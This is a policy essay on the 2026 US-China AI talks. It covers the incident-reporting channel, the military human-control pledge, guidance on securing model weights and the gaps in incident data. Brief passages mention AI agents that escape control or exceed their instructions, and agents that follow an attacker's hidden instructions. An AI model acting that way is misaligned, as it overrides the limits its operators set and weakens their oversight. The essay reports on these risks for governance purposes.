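The two governments had talked about AI before 2026. According to Bucknall and colleagues, they held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

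The talks restarted under President Trump at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The two leaders agreed there to begin government talks on AI, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The Chinese side gave the first account of this agreement, and a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange and not a strong source, noted that the White House hadn't confirmed it. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

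Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the subject for Washington, confirmed in May that the two countries were discussing guardrails. He doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. He planned to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. That sounds more like exporting American rules than exchanging advice. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that some Chinese commentators believed Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage.

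The most concrete results came in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before President Xi's visit to Washington. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Bessent said the discussions had covered agents that get out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, the Arabic news site Arab48 reported.

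On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet. Beijing didn't comment immediately, but the next day *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, using the term AI instead of SI. These are the only items in the 2026 record that both governments have announced in their own words.

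Neither arrangement has much detail. The White House text doesn't name the agencies that will run the channel or the types of incident it covers, according to Arab48. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that the text also gives no starting date and doesn't specify what information each side would send. War on the Rocks notes that there is no enforcement or verification. Before the summit, Trump had played down expectations, writing that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

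Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still gave no starting date for the channel and didn't explain how the two sides would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

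Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese and American accounts are quite different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control. The article doesn't mention the dialogue, the channel or any promise about weapons. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

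No written statement after the talks included the military pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also left the pledge's scope unclear by referring first to "any" military decision and then to "major" military actions. The second phrase could exclude many decisions, such as an air-defence system firing at a drone. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

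| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on guardrails under way | Agreement to start government talks on AI |
| Washington, 25–26 September | A dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | A dialogue, with the next round in November, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19–20 November | Humans to take part in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Closer communication on safety risks; AI to stay under human control |

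It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's article nor AsiaOne's report of his interview after it mentions a session. Competition continued. America's new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met, and Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

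### Whether the talks include weight security

The security of model weights doesn't come up in the quoted White House text, either Xinhua article, or the reported passages of Bessent's speech. The exchange he described concerns testing and human control.

Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations among the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, so testing is an odd choice by their standards. Someone who learns the best way to measure a model's hacking ability also learns something about how to increase it. The paper suggests that rivals may avoid this risk by working to make tests of less sensitive abilities more reliable.

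The talks could come to cover the protection of model weights in two ways. A developer that tests a dangerous model before release has to store it securely during the weeks of testing, so a discussion of testing could reasonably extend to storage. The theft of a model could also count as an incident, in which case the new channel would cover it.

Suppose criminals copy a Chinese company's unreleased hacking model. A useful warning from Beijing to Washington would cover what the model can do, whether the thieves have the decryption key and what they are likely to attack. American hospitals could then fix their most exposed systems first. Beijing wouldn't have to reveal how the thieves got in or how the company noticed. But it would have to admit an embarrassing failure, and it might fear that American intelligence would look for the stolen copy.

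The history of such channels is mildly encouraging. War on the Rocks classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries agreed to create centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. On 31 October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Russia about interference in the American election.

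But that message was an accusation against a rival, which is much easier for a country to make than a report of its own mistakes. Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of the same type.

### What Chinese authorities advise

Chinese authorities publish their own advice on running models securely, and some of it resembles the advice in the NSA's sheets. In March 2025 China's national cybersecurity notification centre warned about Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so anyone who can reach it over the internet can use the model or delete it. The notice advised operators to install updates, accept only local connections, set up firewall rules, require API keys and limit how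 often callers can send requests.

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework covers developers, service providers and users, and is much more general than the Ollama notice. Three controls show where Chinese and Western advice agree and where they differ.

| Control | Chinese advice | Western advice |
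|---|---|---|
| Network access | Local connections only, with firewall rules and API keys (Ollama notice) | Firewalls with allow lists, and authentication for every caller (NSA's 2024 sheet) |
| Working without AI | Important sectors should be able to switch quickly to people or older systems (2024 framework) | Critical infrastructure should keep manual procedures ready (joint advice on tokens, October 2026) |
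| Protecting weights | Lists theft of and tampering with a model's parameters as a risk, with general advice on security (2024 framework) | Two-person control, a restricted zone and interfaces that return little data (NSA's 2024 sheet) |

The United States and China already agree on network access, so an exchange on that topic would add little. They have more to discuss on model weights, where the Chinese framework is vague and the American sheet is brief.

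American and Chinese guidance differs more in its legal status than in its technical content. The American sheets are voluntary, whereas China's cyberspace regulator has recently required safety tests, traceable models and safeguards against technical flaws and loss of control, according to Lee and Hedlin. China's formal standard for generative AI services would be a poor starting point for talks on theft because it is mostly about content.

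### The missing incident data

Lee and Hedlin's main criticism of the incident channel is that neither government yet receives the information it would need to send. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to tell a regulator and sets no deadline. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it cannot enforce them.

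They also argue that the US government spends too little on testing. CAISI has an annual budget of $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. The budget gap is striking, but the model counts are a weak comparison because the British institute also tests American models.

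China's government, by contrast, has broad authority over technology companies but divides supervision of AI among the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the science ministry and others. Some of these bodies lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal logs. Officials have visited laboratories to discuss holding back the most advanced models, but China has no specialised centre like CAISI.

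The criticism is fair, although it slightly understates what the US government can learn. American agencies now ask developers to voluntarily report agents that exceed their instructions, and four developers have disclosed cases. Voluntary reports can give a government some warnings, but it can't tell which ones are missing. They can also come late, as OpenAI's notice to Australia did, and a direct line between governments wouldn't have made that notice arrive any sooner.

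Lee and Hedlin want the United States to make its testing policy public and binding, and to have an industry body or a government agency choose and pay outside auditors. In China, they want the cyberspace regulator to define what companies must report and technical bodies to develop the tests. These reforms could take years. The channel could open sooner for incidents that each government already hears about, if both governments define "incident" the same way.

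The United States and China may not currently agree on what counts as an AI incident. The American definition of a control incident excludes an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, but a Chinese official might well include it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident as an early subject for cooperation, along with rules on what to share and with whom. Delegations from the two countries could start by comparing which of ten hypothetical cases, including the theft of a model, each side would report. Neither would have to reveal anything about its own servers.
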